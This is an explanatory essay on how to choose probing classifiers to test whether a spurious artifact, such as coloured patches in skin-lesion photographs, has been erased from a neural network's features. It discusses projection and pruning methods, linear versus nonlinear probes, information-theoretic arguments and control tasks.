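# Choosing a probe to test whether an artifact was removed from a neural network

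## Artifacts, their removal and probes

An artifact is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Neural networks easily learn to rely on artifacts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention a network that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another that predicted pneumonia from hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays. Such networks score well on data with the same artifacts but fail when the artifact no longer matches the label, as in a picture of a cat with a copyright tag, or when the markers change, as in X-rays from another hospital.

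Engineers who discover an artifact can try to delete it from the network's internal features instead of training a new network. To check the result, they usually train a second, smaller classifier, called a probe, to detect the artifact in the edited features. If the probe fails, they conclude that the artifact is gone. But the result depends on the probe, since a weak one can miss information that remains and a strong one can find traces that no later part of the network would use.

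### A skin-cancer classifier and its coloured patches

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin-lesion photographs, which researchers use to train classifiers for skin cancer. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 19,298 benign images and 2,506 malignant ones. Coloured patches, which have no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous, appear beside the lesion in 8,973 of the benign images (46.5%) and in none of the malignant ones. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) explains that this imbalance arose because the archive pools photographs from independent groups, one of which was studying moles in children and placed large coloured patches next to healthy lesions. Nauta and colleagues describe the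 patches as colour calibration charts, while Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call them band-aids.

Rieger and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on these images learns to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. To measure how strong this effect is, Nauta and colleagues took VGG16, a standard image network pretrained on other pictures, and trained only its final layers on the skin images. When they pasted patches into 361 test images of malignant lesions, sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions labeled malignant) fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Painting artificial skin over the patches in benign images lowered the share correctly labeled benign from 0.999 to 0.788. So the classifier does respond to the lesion itself, but a patch usually outweighs it.

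Suppose a hospital owns this classifier, and an engineer there has to get the patch out of it.

### From an image to 512 numbers

A network processes an image in layers, and at each layer the image has become a list of numbers. Delzer and Bender describe the usual way to cut a network in two at a chosen layer. Everything below the cut is a feature extractor, which turns the image into numbers, and everything above it is a head, which turns the numbers into a diagnosis. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, each responding to some visual pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Averaging each channel over the whole image leaves 512 numbers. This vector, x, is the image's representation at that layer, and each of its entries is a unit. (The real head of VGG16 receives the channels before averaging, but the example is easier to follow if it receives the averages.)

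Each image is then a point in a 512-dimensional space. If the network encodes patches at all, images with a patch tend to lie somewhat apart from images without one.

### Removal by projection

Projection starts with an estimate of the direction in which a patch shifts the points. The engineer fits a linear classifier that separates benign images with a patch from benign images without one. Malignant images are left out. They never contain a patch, so including them would tilt the estimated direction towards the difference between malignant and benign, which the network should keep. The classifier's weights form a vector at right angles to its boundary, and dividing that vector by its length gives the artifact direction, the unit vector v.

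The product v·x (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) measures how far an image lies along v. The edit subtracts that component:

x′ = x − (v·x)v

With two units instead of 512, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10). Then v·x = 11, and x′ = (5, 10) − (6.6, 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). Now v·x′ = 0, as it is for every other image after the edit, so position along v no longer distinguishes patched from unpatched images. The edit does not change the components perpendicular to v.

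Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, applies this projection and then adds back (v·z)v, where z is the average representation of images without the artifact. This gives every image the same component along v as the average clean image, so clean images should barely change. The engineer inserts the operation as an extra layer and can often leave the rest of the network unchanged. The method assumes that all other concepts are orthogonal to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. When it fails, the projection removes some information about the lesion along with the patch. Clean images lose this information too, because the projection applies to every image.

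One projection may also remove too little, because several directions can each carry part of the signal. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a new linear classifier to the projected vectors, projects out its direction, and repeats until a new linear classifier does no better than chance. For a yes-or-no artifact, each round removes one dimension, and many rounds may be needed, since Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender in word vectors spans dozens to hundreds of directions. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), replaces the repeated fitting with a single formula that provably stops every linear classifier from detecting the concept, while changing the representations as little as possible.

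### Removal by pruning units

Unit pruning acts on individual entries of the vector. The engineer runs patched and unpatched benign images through the network, computes each unit's average activation in the two groups, and ranks the units by the difference. The engineer then takes the units that respond most to patches, perhaps 20 of the 512, and sets them to zero for every later image.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used a version of this on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites CLIP's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given image. They then zeroed features of the autoencoder rather than CLIP's own units, choosing those whose average activation rose by more than a set threshold when the misleading cue was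 present.

Other selection rules need no artifact labels. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) compares a unit's median activation on misclassified and correctly classified images of the same class, zeroes the units whose median is higher on the misclassified images, and retrains the last layer. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) shrinks units instead of zeroing them. It multiplies each activation a by E[a²]/(E[a²] + λ), where E[a²] is the unit's average squared activation on clean images and λ sets the strength of the pruning. The weaker a unit's activation on clean images, the closer this factor is to zero.

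Setting a unit to zero is a projection with a v that has a 1 in that unit's place and 0 everywhere else. Pruning 20 units therefore removes 20 directions, each aligned with a single unit. This should work well if the patch signal is concentrated in a few units and badly if it is spread across hundreds. A unit may also respond to both patches and some real property of lesions, in which case zeroing it removes both signals. Linhardt and colleagues encountered this problem and proposed a variant that prunes combinations of units, found by principal component analysis.

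### Training and scoring a probe

After either kind of edit, the engineer wants to measure the residual information, meaning any information left in the edited vector about whether a patch is present. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a classifier that maps a layer's representation to some property. The procedure for the patch is as follows.

1. Freeze the network, with the edit in place.
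2. Run the benign images through it and store each edited vector with its label, patch or no patch.
3. Set aside some of the images, say a fifth, as a test set.
4. Fit the probe to the remaining vectors.
5. Count how often the probe is right on the test set.

The last step measures accuracy on held-out images because a flexible probe can reach 100% on the training images by memorizing them. The probe, called an attacker, must also be trained from scratch after the removal. The linear classifier that supplied v can't serve as the test because the edit deletes the one component it responds to, so it would fail no matter how much information survived in other directions.

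Held-out accuracy can be interpreted only by comparing it with the accuracy of a probe that ignores the representation. Of the 19,298 benign images, 10,325 have no patch, so always answering "no patch" is right 53.5% of the time. This is the majority-class baseline, and it varies between datasets. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) removed gender or race from language model representations and had baselines of 53.7%, 50.1% and 63.1% on three datasets. An accuracy of 60% would suggest leftover information on the first two datasets but would be worse than always guessing the majority class on the third.

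Many of the patched photographs in ISIC show children's moles, so they may also differ from the other images in skin, lesion or camera. A probe could then use those differences to predict the patch label even if the removal method had deleted every trace of the patch itself. Pasting patches into unpatched images, as Nauta and colleagues did with malignant lesions, would give the engineer pairs of images that differ in little besides the patch, which makes them better for probing than ISIC's own patched images.

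### Probe families and capacity

The engineer also has to decide what sort of classifier the probe may be. A probe family is the set of functions from which training selects one, such as all linear classifiers on 512 numbers. Four kinds of probe are common in tests of removal:

- A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers and compares it with a threshold. It has 513 adjustable parameters and a flat boundary.
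- A multilayer probe, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), first passes the numbers through one or more layers of simple nonlinear units, so its boundary can bend. With a single hidden layer of 100 units it has 51,401 parameters.
- A kernel probe scores a new vector by its similarity to the training vectors, weighting each of them by an amount that it learns. With the popular RBF kernel, similarity fades with distance, and the boundary can curve around clusters.
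- A nearest-neighbour probe has no parameters to fit. It finds the few stored training vectors closest to the new one and returns their most common label.

Simai and colleagues used all but the linear kind. Their main probe was a five-layer MLP, the strongest in their search. They also used a four-layer MLP, an RBF-kernel probe and a nearest-neighbour probe, in case one kind missed something another could detect.

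These families differ in capacity, which is how many different labelings of the data a family can fit. When opposite corners of a square share a label and adjacent corners don't, no straight line separates the two labels, but a small MLP can. A linear probe's capacity grows with the number of dimensions. With 512 numbers per image, it can fit any labeling of 513 images, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. A probe that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour can fit any labeling of any number of distinct training images. Larger probes need more training examples, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out.

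### What "removed" can mean

Suppose that the engineer projects out v, trains a linear probe, and gets a held-out accuracy of 53.6%, a hair above the baseline. The claim that the patch is gone could now mean three different things:

- The classifier no longer uses the patch, so pasting one beside a malignant lesion leaves the diagnosis alone.
- No simple classifier, for instance no linear one, can read the patch from the representation.
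- The representation contains no information about the patch, so no classifier of any kind could beat the baseline, even with unlimited training data.

The no-information claim is the strongest. If it holds, simple classifiers cannot detect the patch, and the head cannot use it, provided that everything the head receives passes through the edited layer. Belrose and colleagues state the general principle that a network's output cannot contain more information about a concept than the hidden state it is computed from.

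A head whose output doesn't depend on the patch may still receive plenty of information about it. Nauta and colleagues came close to demonstrating this when they painted over the patches in the training images and trained the classifier again. Pasted patches then lowered sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, a large drop but much smaller than before. If the retraining again left the convolutional layers frozen, both classifiers turn a given photograph into the same 512 numbers. Any probe on those numbers would give both classifiers the same score, even though the original depends on patches far more.

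*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared seven methods for making an image classifier forget a whole class of images, a task related to artifact removal. Several methods reduced the classifier's accuracy on that class to zero, but a linear probe could still recover the class from the classifier's representations.

The classifier may still use the patch even when a linear probe fails to detect it. The head of VGG16 has three layers with nonlinear steps between them, so it may respond to patterns that no weighted sum of the 512 numbers can isolate.

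A probe can directly test claims about readability and information. For readability, the engineer specifies a family of probes, trains the best one in it and looks at the score. For information, a probe that clearly beats the baseline refutes the claim, but if it fails, a different probe might still succeed. A probe gives only indirect evidence about use. Belinkov attributes this to the probe being trained separately from the network, so its accuracy does not show whether the network's own predictions depend on the same information. To find that out, the engineer has to change the patch, or its trace in the representation, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

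## Why neither weak nor strong probes settle whether an artifact is gone

After projecting out v, the engineer has to decide which probe family the attacker will come from. A sceptic can object to any choice, with an argument in four steps:

1. If the family is too simple for the way in which the edited vectors encode the patch, even its best member will score at the baseline. So a failed probe does not show that the patch is gone.
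2. If the family is flexible enough and has enough training data, one of its members will detect the patch after almost any edit. So a successful probe does not show that the edit was a bad one.
3. No family in between avoids both problems.
4. Therefore no probe score settles whether the patch is gone.

A small example proves the claim about simple families. The claim about flexible families holds for probes with unlimited data, but it is much less clear that it holds for any probe an engineer could train.

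### An artifact that a linear probe cannot find

Take a representation with only three features, and let the images form four clusters of equal size:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | no |

This representation encodes the patch twice. The feature x3 encodes it directly, and x1 and x2 have the same sign exactly when a patch is present.

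Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, computes a score w·x + b for each image and converts it into a probability. Training picks the w and b with the lowest log loss, which is the average −log₂ of the probability the probe gives the correct answer. On these images the probe puts all its weight on x3 and classifies every image correctly.

The artifact direction v is therefore (0, 0, 1), and projecting it out sets x3 to zero everywhere. Images with a patch are now at (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), which average to (0, 0, 0). Images without one are at (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), which average to the same point. So whatever w is, the average score in both groups is b. Spreading the scores around b raises the log loss, because a shift in the wrong direction adds more loss than an equal shift in the right direction saves. The probe therefore does best when it sets w to zero and gives every image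 a probability of one half, which yields a log loss of one bit, the same as chance.

A probe that also receives the product x1·x2 still scores 100%, as does a network with two hidden units. One unit outputs x1 + x2 if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same with −x1 − x2. Their outputs add up to 2 with a patch and 0 without. VGG16's nonlinear head could therefore use the signal that logistic regression misses.

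The standard removal methods would also miss it. INLP with logistic regression would stop after this one round. LEACE would make the same edit, which would satisfy its guarantee. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this guarantee amounts to giving the two groups equal means.

The probe is uninformative only in terms of log loss. A straight line can still classify three of the four clusters correctly. If images with x1 + x2 greater than 1 are labeled patched, only the cluster at (−1, −1) is wrong. An attacker that maximized accuracy directly would find this line and score 75%. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe a probe that always gives the correct answer a probability just above one half. It is right every time, yet its log loss is barely below one bit.

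The arrangement of four clusters, one in each quadrant, also comes from their paper. They used it to show that even a head without hidden layers can recover an erased concept if it chooses among at least four classes. Such a head can assign each quadrant to its own class, so the predicted class reveals the concept.

Real networks may seldom encode anything as the agreement of two features. Many interpretability researchers work from the hypothesis that networks encode information linearly, although Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite strong evidence of exceptions. But even if the hypothesis is mostly right, it gives little reason to rely on a linear attacker after an edit. Projection deletes the part of the signal that a linear classifier can read, so whatever survives is likely to be the part that it can't. A linear attacker therefore looks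 only for what the edit has just removed. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe existing erasure methods as still vulnerable to nonlinear attackers.

### Layers that lose no information

The case against flexible probes goes back to Hewitt and Liang (2019), who wrote in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation is a lossless encoding of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. This is different from the worry that a large probe memorizes its training labels, though people often confuse the two. A lossless encoding contains the information, so a probe that extracts it will also succeed on new images, unlike one that has only memorized its labels.

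Information theory makes the point about lossless encodings precise. Let Z be the patch label and X the representation. The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty about the patch before anyone looks at the image. With patches in 46.5% of the benign images, it is 0.996 bits. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector. The difference is the mutual information between them:

I(Z; X) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

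The data-processing inequality holds that for any function f,

I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X)

Processing can discard information about the patch but can't create any. Now suppose that f is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output. Then some function g turns every output back into its input, and applying the inequality to g gives

I(Z; X) = I(Z; g(f(X))) ≤ I(Z; f(X))

Each side is at most as large as the other, so they are equal. A coloured patch is visible in a photograph, so the photograph contains all 0.996 bits of information about whether the patch is there, and so does every layer that keeps different photographs distinct.

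Whether a layer gives different images different vectors depends on the network. VGG16 normally takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three 8-bit colour values each, or about 1.2 million bits. A vector of 512 numbers, at 32 bits each, holds only 16,384 bits, so some images must share a vector. But almost all possible images look like static, and two real skin photographs are extremely unlikely to agree in all 512 numbers.

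Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard text-generating transformer with randomly initialized weights gives different prompts different vectors with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector. Their proof assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not cover VGG16, whose units output exactly zero for every negative input. They leave vision transformers as an open problem.

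Projecting out v rarely makes two different vectors x and y coincide. It does so only if x − y is an exact multiple of v, meaning x and y already matched in the other 511 directions. Pruning 20 units makes two vectors coincide only if they already matched in the remaining 492. In the toy example, removing x3 leaves all four clusters separate.

The engineer hopes that pasting a patch into a photograph moves its vector only along v, the direction the edit removes. If so, the edit would give every patched photograph the same vector as its unpatched twin, and would remove all the information about the patch, provided that the lesions in the two groups were otherwise alike. But if the patch also shifts the vector even slightly in other directions, the twins stay distinct and the information survives in principle. A probe with unlimited capacity and data would then detect the patch after both good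 and bad edits, so it couldn't distinguish them.

No engineer has such an attacker, though, and a vector can be unique to one input without any practical probe being able to read it. If photographs are encrypted with a fixed key, each one gets a unique scrambled file that still contains all the information about the patch, but no practical probe could beat the baseline on those files. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, where injectivity guarantees that only one input fits the activations, but finding that input efficiently is hard.

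Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) without error from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a language model. But they used a purpose-built search that runs the network on one candidate token after another. A probe learns only from labeled examples, and here it would have about 15,400 if the engineer sets aside a fifth of the benign images. Injectivity doesn't establish whether that is enough to find a surviving trace of the patch, so the engineer would have to test it.

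### Memorization

Held-out examples expose memorization only if they really are new. In language data they often aren't. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Because the same words turn up in the training and test sentences, a probe that has memorized one label per word does well on both. (Their remedy, selectivity, subtracts the probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on the real ones.)

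Skin photographs could have the same problem if pictures of one patient ended up on both sides of the split. A probe could then identify the patient and base its prediction on whether the earlier picture had a patch. The engineer can prevent this by keeping all of a patient's pictures on the same side, as He and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

Sutter and colleagues found something similar when they trained flexible functions on a language model's activations. The task was to predict which of two named people receives something. The functions worked well on held-out sentences but failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

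More training data makes it harder for a probe of fixed size to memorize, but easier for it to learn to undo a lossless encoding. So if the probe performs better on patients outside its training set when it is trained on more data, memorization can't explain the improvement.

### The case for always using the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the idea of lossless layers to BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector that also depends on the rest of the sentence. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for different sentences or positions. If we ignore rounding, as they did, this assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors.

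From this they proved, by applying the data-processing inequality twice, as above, that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. So if probing means measuring mutual information, researchers don't need to train a probe to know whether BERT encodes grammar.

Pimentel and colleagues also drew a practical conclusion. On average, no probe can have a log loss below H(Z|X), so its loss on new data sets a floor under the mutual information:

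I(Z; X) ≥ H(Z) − loss

Suppose that on the edited skin images a linear attacker has a held-out loss of 0.99 bits and a multilayer attacker has one of 0.60. The linear result shows that at least 0.006 bits of information about the patch remain, and the multilayer result shows that at least 0.396 bits do. Both bounds are correct, but the second is closer to the actual amount. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) likewise attributes the low estimates of linear probes to their limited capacity. By this reasoning, one should always use the probe that performs best, however complex it is. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, and Pimentel and colleagues therefore rejected that choice as a false dichotomy.

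Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction by splitting the loss into its parts:

loss = H(Z) − I(Z; X) + KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The loss can therefore be low because the representation contains a lot of information or because the probe has fitted the task well.

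Since KL can't be negative, a loss clearly below H(Z) on new images proves that information remains. But comparing losses before and after an edit doesn't show how much information the edit removed. If the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.90 bits, the vectors may have lost information, or they may hold the same information in a form that the probe fits badly. If the edit kept all the vectors distinct, the whole rise comes from the worse fit.

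The main reply to the best-probe position is that how easily information can be extracted matters more than whether it exists. Pimentel and colleagues conceded that BERT might make grammatical information easier to extract, but knew of no satisfactory measure of ease. They noted that counting a probe's layers is not an adequate measure, since a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function over a bounded range if it has enough units.

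Pimentel and colleagues' own results show that probes can fail to extract much of the information a representation contains. A BERT vector identifies the word it stands for, so it must contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech as fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Yet with the best probes they could train, BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText. They attribute this to limited training data.

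A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the position in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They argued that mutual information describes what someone could extract if they already knew the true relation between vectors and labels, whereas a probe has to learn that relation from examples. So they measured how much information a probe can extract as the number of examples grows from one to an entire corpus. Random word vectors and fastText vectors contain the same information about parts of speech, because both identify the word, but probes needed many more examples to extract it from the random vectors.

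An edit can make the patch harder to detect without destroying any information about it. If a hundred photographs were enough to train a good patch detector before the edit and ten thousand are needed after it, the engineer has accomplished something. I think the better reply to the sceptic is to ask how many photographs the detector needs, because an edit can change that number, while the information itself is nearly always still there.

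Ease of extraction comes in degrees, however, and nobody has established how much capacity makes a probe too strong. Sutter and colleagues write that the probing literature never resolved this question, and they found the same problem in causal abstraction, a method that was supposed to improve on probing. Researchers who use it learn a map from a network's activations to the variables of some algorithm, then swap activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. With a flexible enough map, Sutter and colleagues got 100% agreement even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, agreement followed the network's ability more closely, but they could not formally justify preferring linear maps for that reason. Pasting a patch into a photograph and checking the diagnosis requires no learned map, so it avoids this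 problem, but it tests only whether the classifier uses the patch.

### Finding a feature and certifying its absence

Most of this debate concerns researchers who are looking for a feature. For example, they might train a probe to predict parts of speech and, if it succeeds, want to conclude that the network represents parts of speech. They worry about false positives, where the probe learns the task itself even though the network doesn't represent the feature. Simpler probes make this less likely, which is why linear probes came to seem the cautious choice.

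An engineer testing a removal hopes the probe will find nothing, so the dangerous error is a false negative, in which the probe misses the patch and the hospital starts using a classifier whose diagnoses the patch still affects. Simpler probes make this error more likely, so preferring linear probes is cautious when searching for features but lenient when testing a removal.

Success is also easier to interpret in a test of removal. If an attacker clearly beats the baseline on photographs of new patients, the edited vectors still contain information about whether a patch is present, however much the probe had to learn to extract it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) says that, in general, a probe's success is good evidence that information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that information is absent. The engineer still has to find out whether the remaining information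 matters and, if the attacker fails, whether the failure means anything.

Information left after an edit may not matter, because a head can receive it without using it. In the toy example, the edit stops a head that relies only on x3 from using the artifact, but not a head that relies on the size of x1 + x2. A nonlinear attacker scores 100% in both cases. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) notes that the amount of information a network could extract from a representation is only an upper bound on the amount it does extract.

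The attacker may also succeed without detecting the patch, for instance by recognizing children's moles. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on such correlated features even when the artifact's own features would give it 100% accuracy. Their proof covers linear probes that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If a lesion feature happens to match the patch label among those few examples, giving it some weight increases the distance, so training gives it weight even though accuracy can't improve. The classifier that supplies v can also give weight to lesion features, and the projection then deletes part of the lesion signal.

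A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may have had too little data, been poorly trained or, like logistic regression in the toy example, been unable to express the right rule. He and colleagues point out that if the engineer fits LEACE to a set of images and then fully trains a linear probe on the same images, the probe is guaranteed to fail because it must give them all the same score. That failure is no evidence about new images.

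A probe that fails on the whole dataset can still succeed within a subgroup. Among the toy images where x1 is +1, a patch is present exactly when x2 is +1, so logistic regression is perfect again. If x1 recorded which of two cameras took the photograph, anyone who knew the camera could use a linear probe to detect the patch from the edited vector. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage when the groups are the classes of the main task, and they advise checking the attacker's score in each group separately.

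Running the attacker on the unedited vectors first can reveal a faulty training procedure but not an unsuitable probe family, since logistic regression is perfect on the unedited toy data and useless after the edit. For a more demanding check, an engineer can plant an artificial signal that survives the projection, such as the agreement of two features, and see whether the attacker detects it. If the attacker detects several such signals from about as many training images but still fails on the real patch, the engineer has some reason to believe that probes of similar strength cannot detect the patch.

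## Control tasks and selectivity

When a probe scores well, some of its accuracy may come from memorization. To find out how much, Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on a second task that it could solve only by memorizing, and compared the two scores.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang's main experiment used part-of-speech tagging. The probe receives the vector for one word in a sentence and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. If they drew the adjective tag for "walk", it counted as an adjective in every sentence, even where it was really a noun or a verb. They drew tags in proportion to their frequency in real text, so that guessing would work about equally well on both tasks.

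Grammar doesn't help a probe predict random tags. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and output the tag that word had in training. For words that never occurred in training, it can do no better than chance. Each word also has to keep the same tag in every sentence. If each occurrence of "walk" had its own random tag, nothing learned in training would carry over to new sentences, and every probe would score at chance.

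Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence. The results, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
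| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large MLP learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorizes many of the arbitrary tags.

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the MLP's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could also raise selectivity, but only at some settings. Training on fewer sentences could raise it too, presumably because one grammatical rule covers many words while random tags have to be learned word by word. Dropout, which was the most popular way to restrain probes, sets random entries to zero during training. It did not help, leaving the large MLP with a selectivity of 4.1.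 Stopping training early also made little difference to tagging.

Researchers usually judge such methods by whether they narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. That gap doesn't show whether a probe has memorized tags, because memorized tags also work on the test sentences.

Selectivity is still commonly used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy, and *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) requires a probe to reach a minimum selectivity before its success counts.

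### What control accuracy depends on

Hewitt and Liang randomized the labels and left the representation unchanged. Pimentel and colleagues, who favoured always using the best probe, kept the real labels and randomized the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz argued that the two controls are equivalent when both are measured in log loss.

Their argument applies the decomposition of the loss to each task. Write Z for the real label, C for the control label and X for the representation. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives

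control loss − real loss = I(Z; X) − I(C; X) + KL(C) − KL(Z) + constant

where KL(C) and KL(Z) measure how badly the probe fits each task. Zhu and Rudzicz assumed that the control labels are independent of the representation, so that I(C; X) is zero. If the probe also fits both tasks equally well, the KL terms cancel, and what remains is the information about the real label plus a constant. Randomizing the representation leads to an expression of the same form.

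However, the independence assumption doesn't fit Hewitt and Liang's control task. Once they have drawn the tags, the word determines the tag, and the vector largely determines the word. So I(C; X) is close to its maximum instead of zero, and the control loss is almost entirely fitting error. The subtraction then compares how hard the two tasks are to learn instead of isolating the information about the real label.

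The experiments don't show much agreement either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with over 10,000 settings on three languages and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. Correlations between the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion were comparable, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. Zhu and Rudzicz therefore describe the agreement between the two criteria as high, but such low values suggest that all of these rankings are unstable. Someone who chooses a probe by one criterion can't expect to choose the same probe by the other.

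In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) froze the language model GPT-2, placed 200 trainable vectors in front of each sentence, and had GPT-2 output the tag itself, without a separate classifier. This method predicted randomly assigned tags with 74.48% accuracy, compared with 69.58% for an MLP and 48.75% for logistic regression. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.80 points.

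But when they gave GPT-2 random weights, prompting fell to 7.66% on the control task, barely above the 6.58% that comes from always choosing the most common tag. The MLP still scored 45.71%. By this measure, prompting learned the least on its own, the opposite of the selectivity result. Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe itself can learn a control task. If so, replacing GPT-2's weights should have made no difference.

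Only the probe can learn which random tag goes with which word, but it has to get the word from the representation, so control accuracy depends on both. Hewitt and Liang already found evidence of this in ELMo, where the linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that it is harder to tell which word a vector stands for in the second layer.

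The objection matters less when someone compares ordinary probes on one fixed representation. Logistic regression was more selective than the MLP on GPT-2 with either set of weights, though only slightly with the random ones. The objection matters more for comparisons before and after an edit. An edit that makes words harder to tell apart will lower control accuracy and so raise selectivity, even if it doesn't affect the property being tested.

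Selectivity can be negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports this for two properties of a word's place in the sentence structure, because the probe could identify the word more easily than the structure. In other tasks from the same work, no probe could learn the control task because the training and test sets had no word sequences in common. The control score was below zero, where zero is as good as always predicting the average, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the score on the real task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) concludes that control tasks don't apply when the training and test words are different.

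### Choosing what gets a random label

Skin photographs pose the same difficulty, since each one normally occurs only once. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) encountered it with news articles. They built a control task for parts of speech but not for article topics, because the method of giving each word a label has no equivalent when the whole text has one label.

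Words made a good basis for a control task because they recur in the test data, a probe can recognize them, and they predict the real tag. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, got 86% of English tags right by looking each word up in a dictionary built from the training labels. The engineer needs something a probe can use as a similar shortcut to the patch label, and the candidates are the image itself, the patient, and the camera or hospital.

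**A random label for each image.** The simplest control shuffles the patch labels among all the benign images. No probe can predict the shuffled label of a new image, so even a very large probe can't reliably beat the 53.5% accuracy that comes from always answering "no patch". Selectivity is then just accuracy minus this baseline, which the engineer already knew. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) randomly assigns one of four answers to each question in a visual test and takes low control accuracy as a sign that the probe family isn't responsible for the result. But unless questions recur between the training and test sets, every probe will score about 25% regardless of its capacity.

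Shuffling the labels can also expose a faulty procedure, such as training many probes and reporting the one with the best test score, because that procedure would beat the baseline on shuffled labels too. Accuracy on the training images with shuffled labels measures how much a probe can memorize, which is how Pimentel and colleagues used it in *Pareto Probing*.

**Giving each patient a random label** tests whether a probe recognizes patients and remembers their labels. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues applied this control to classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from smartphone recordings. They shuffled the diagnoses among the participants, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label. They also split the recordings at random, so that everyone appeared in both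 the training and the test set.

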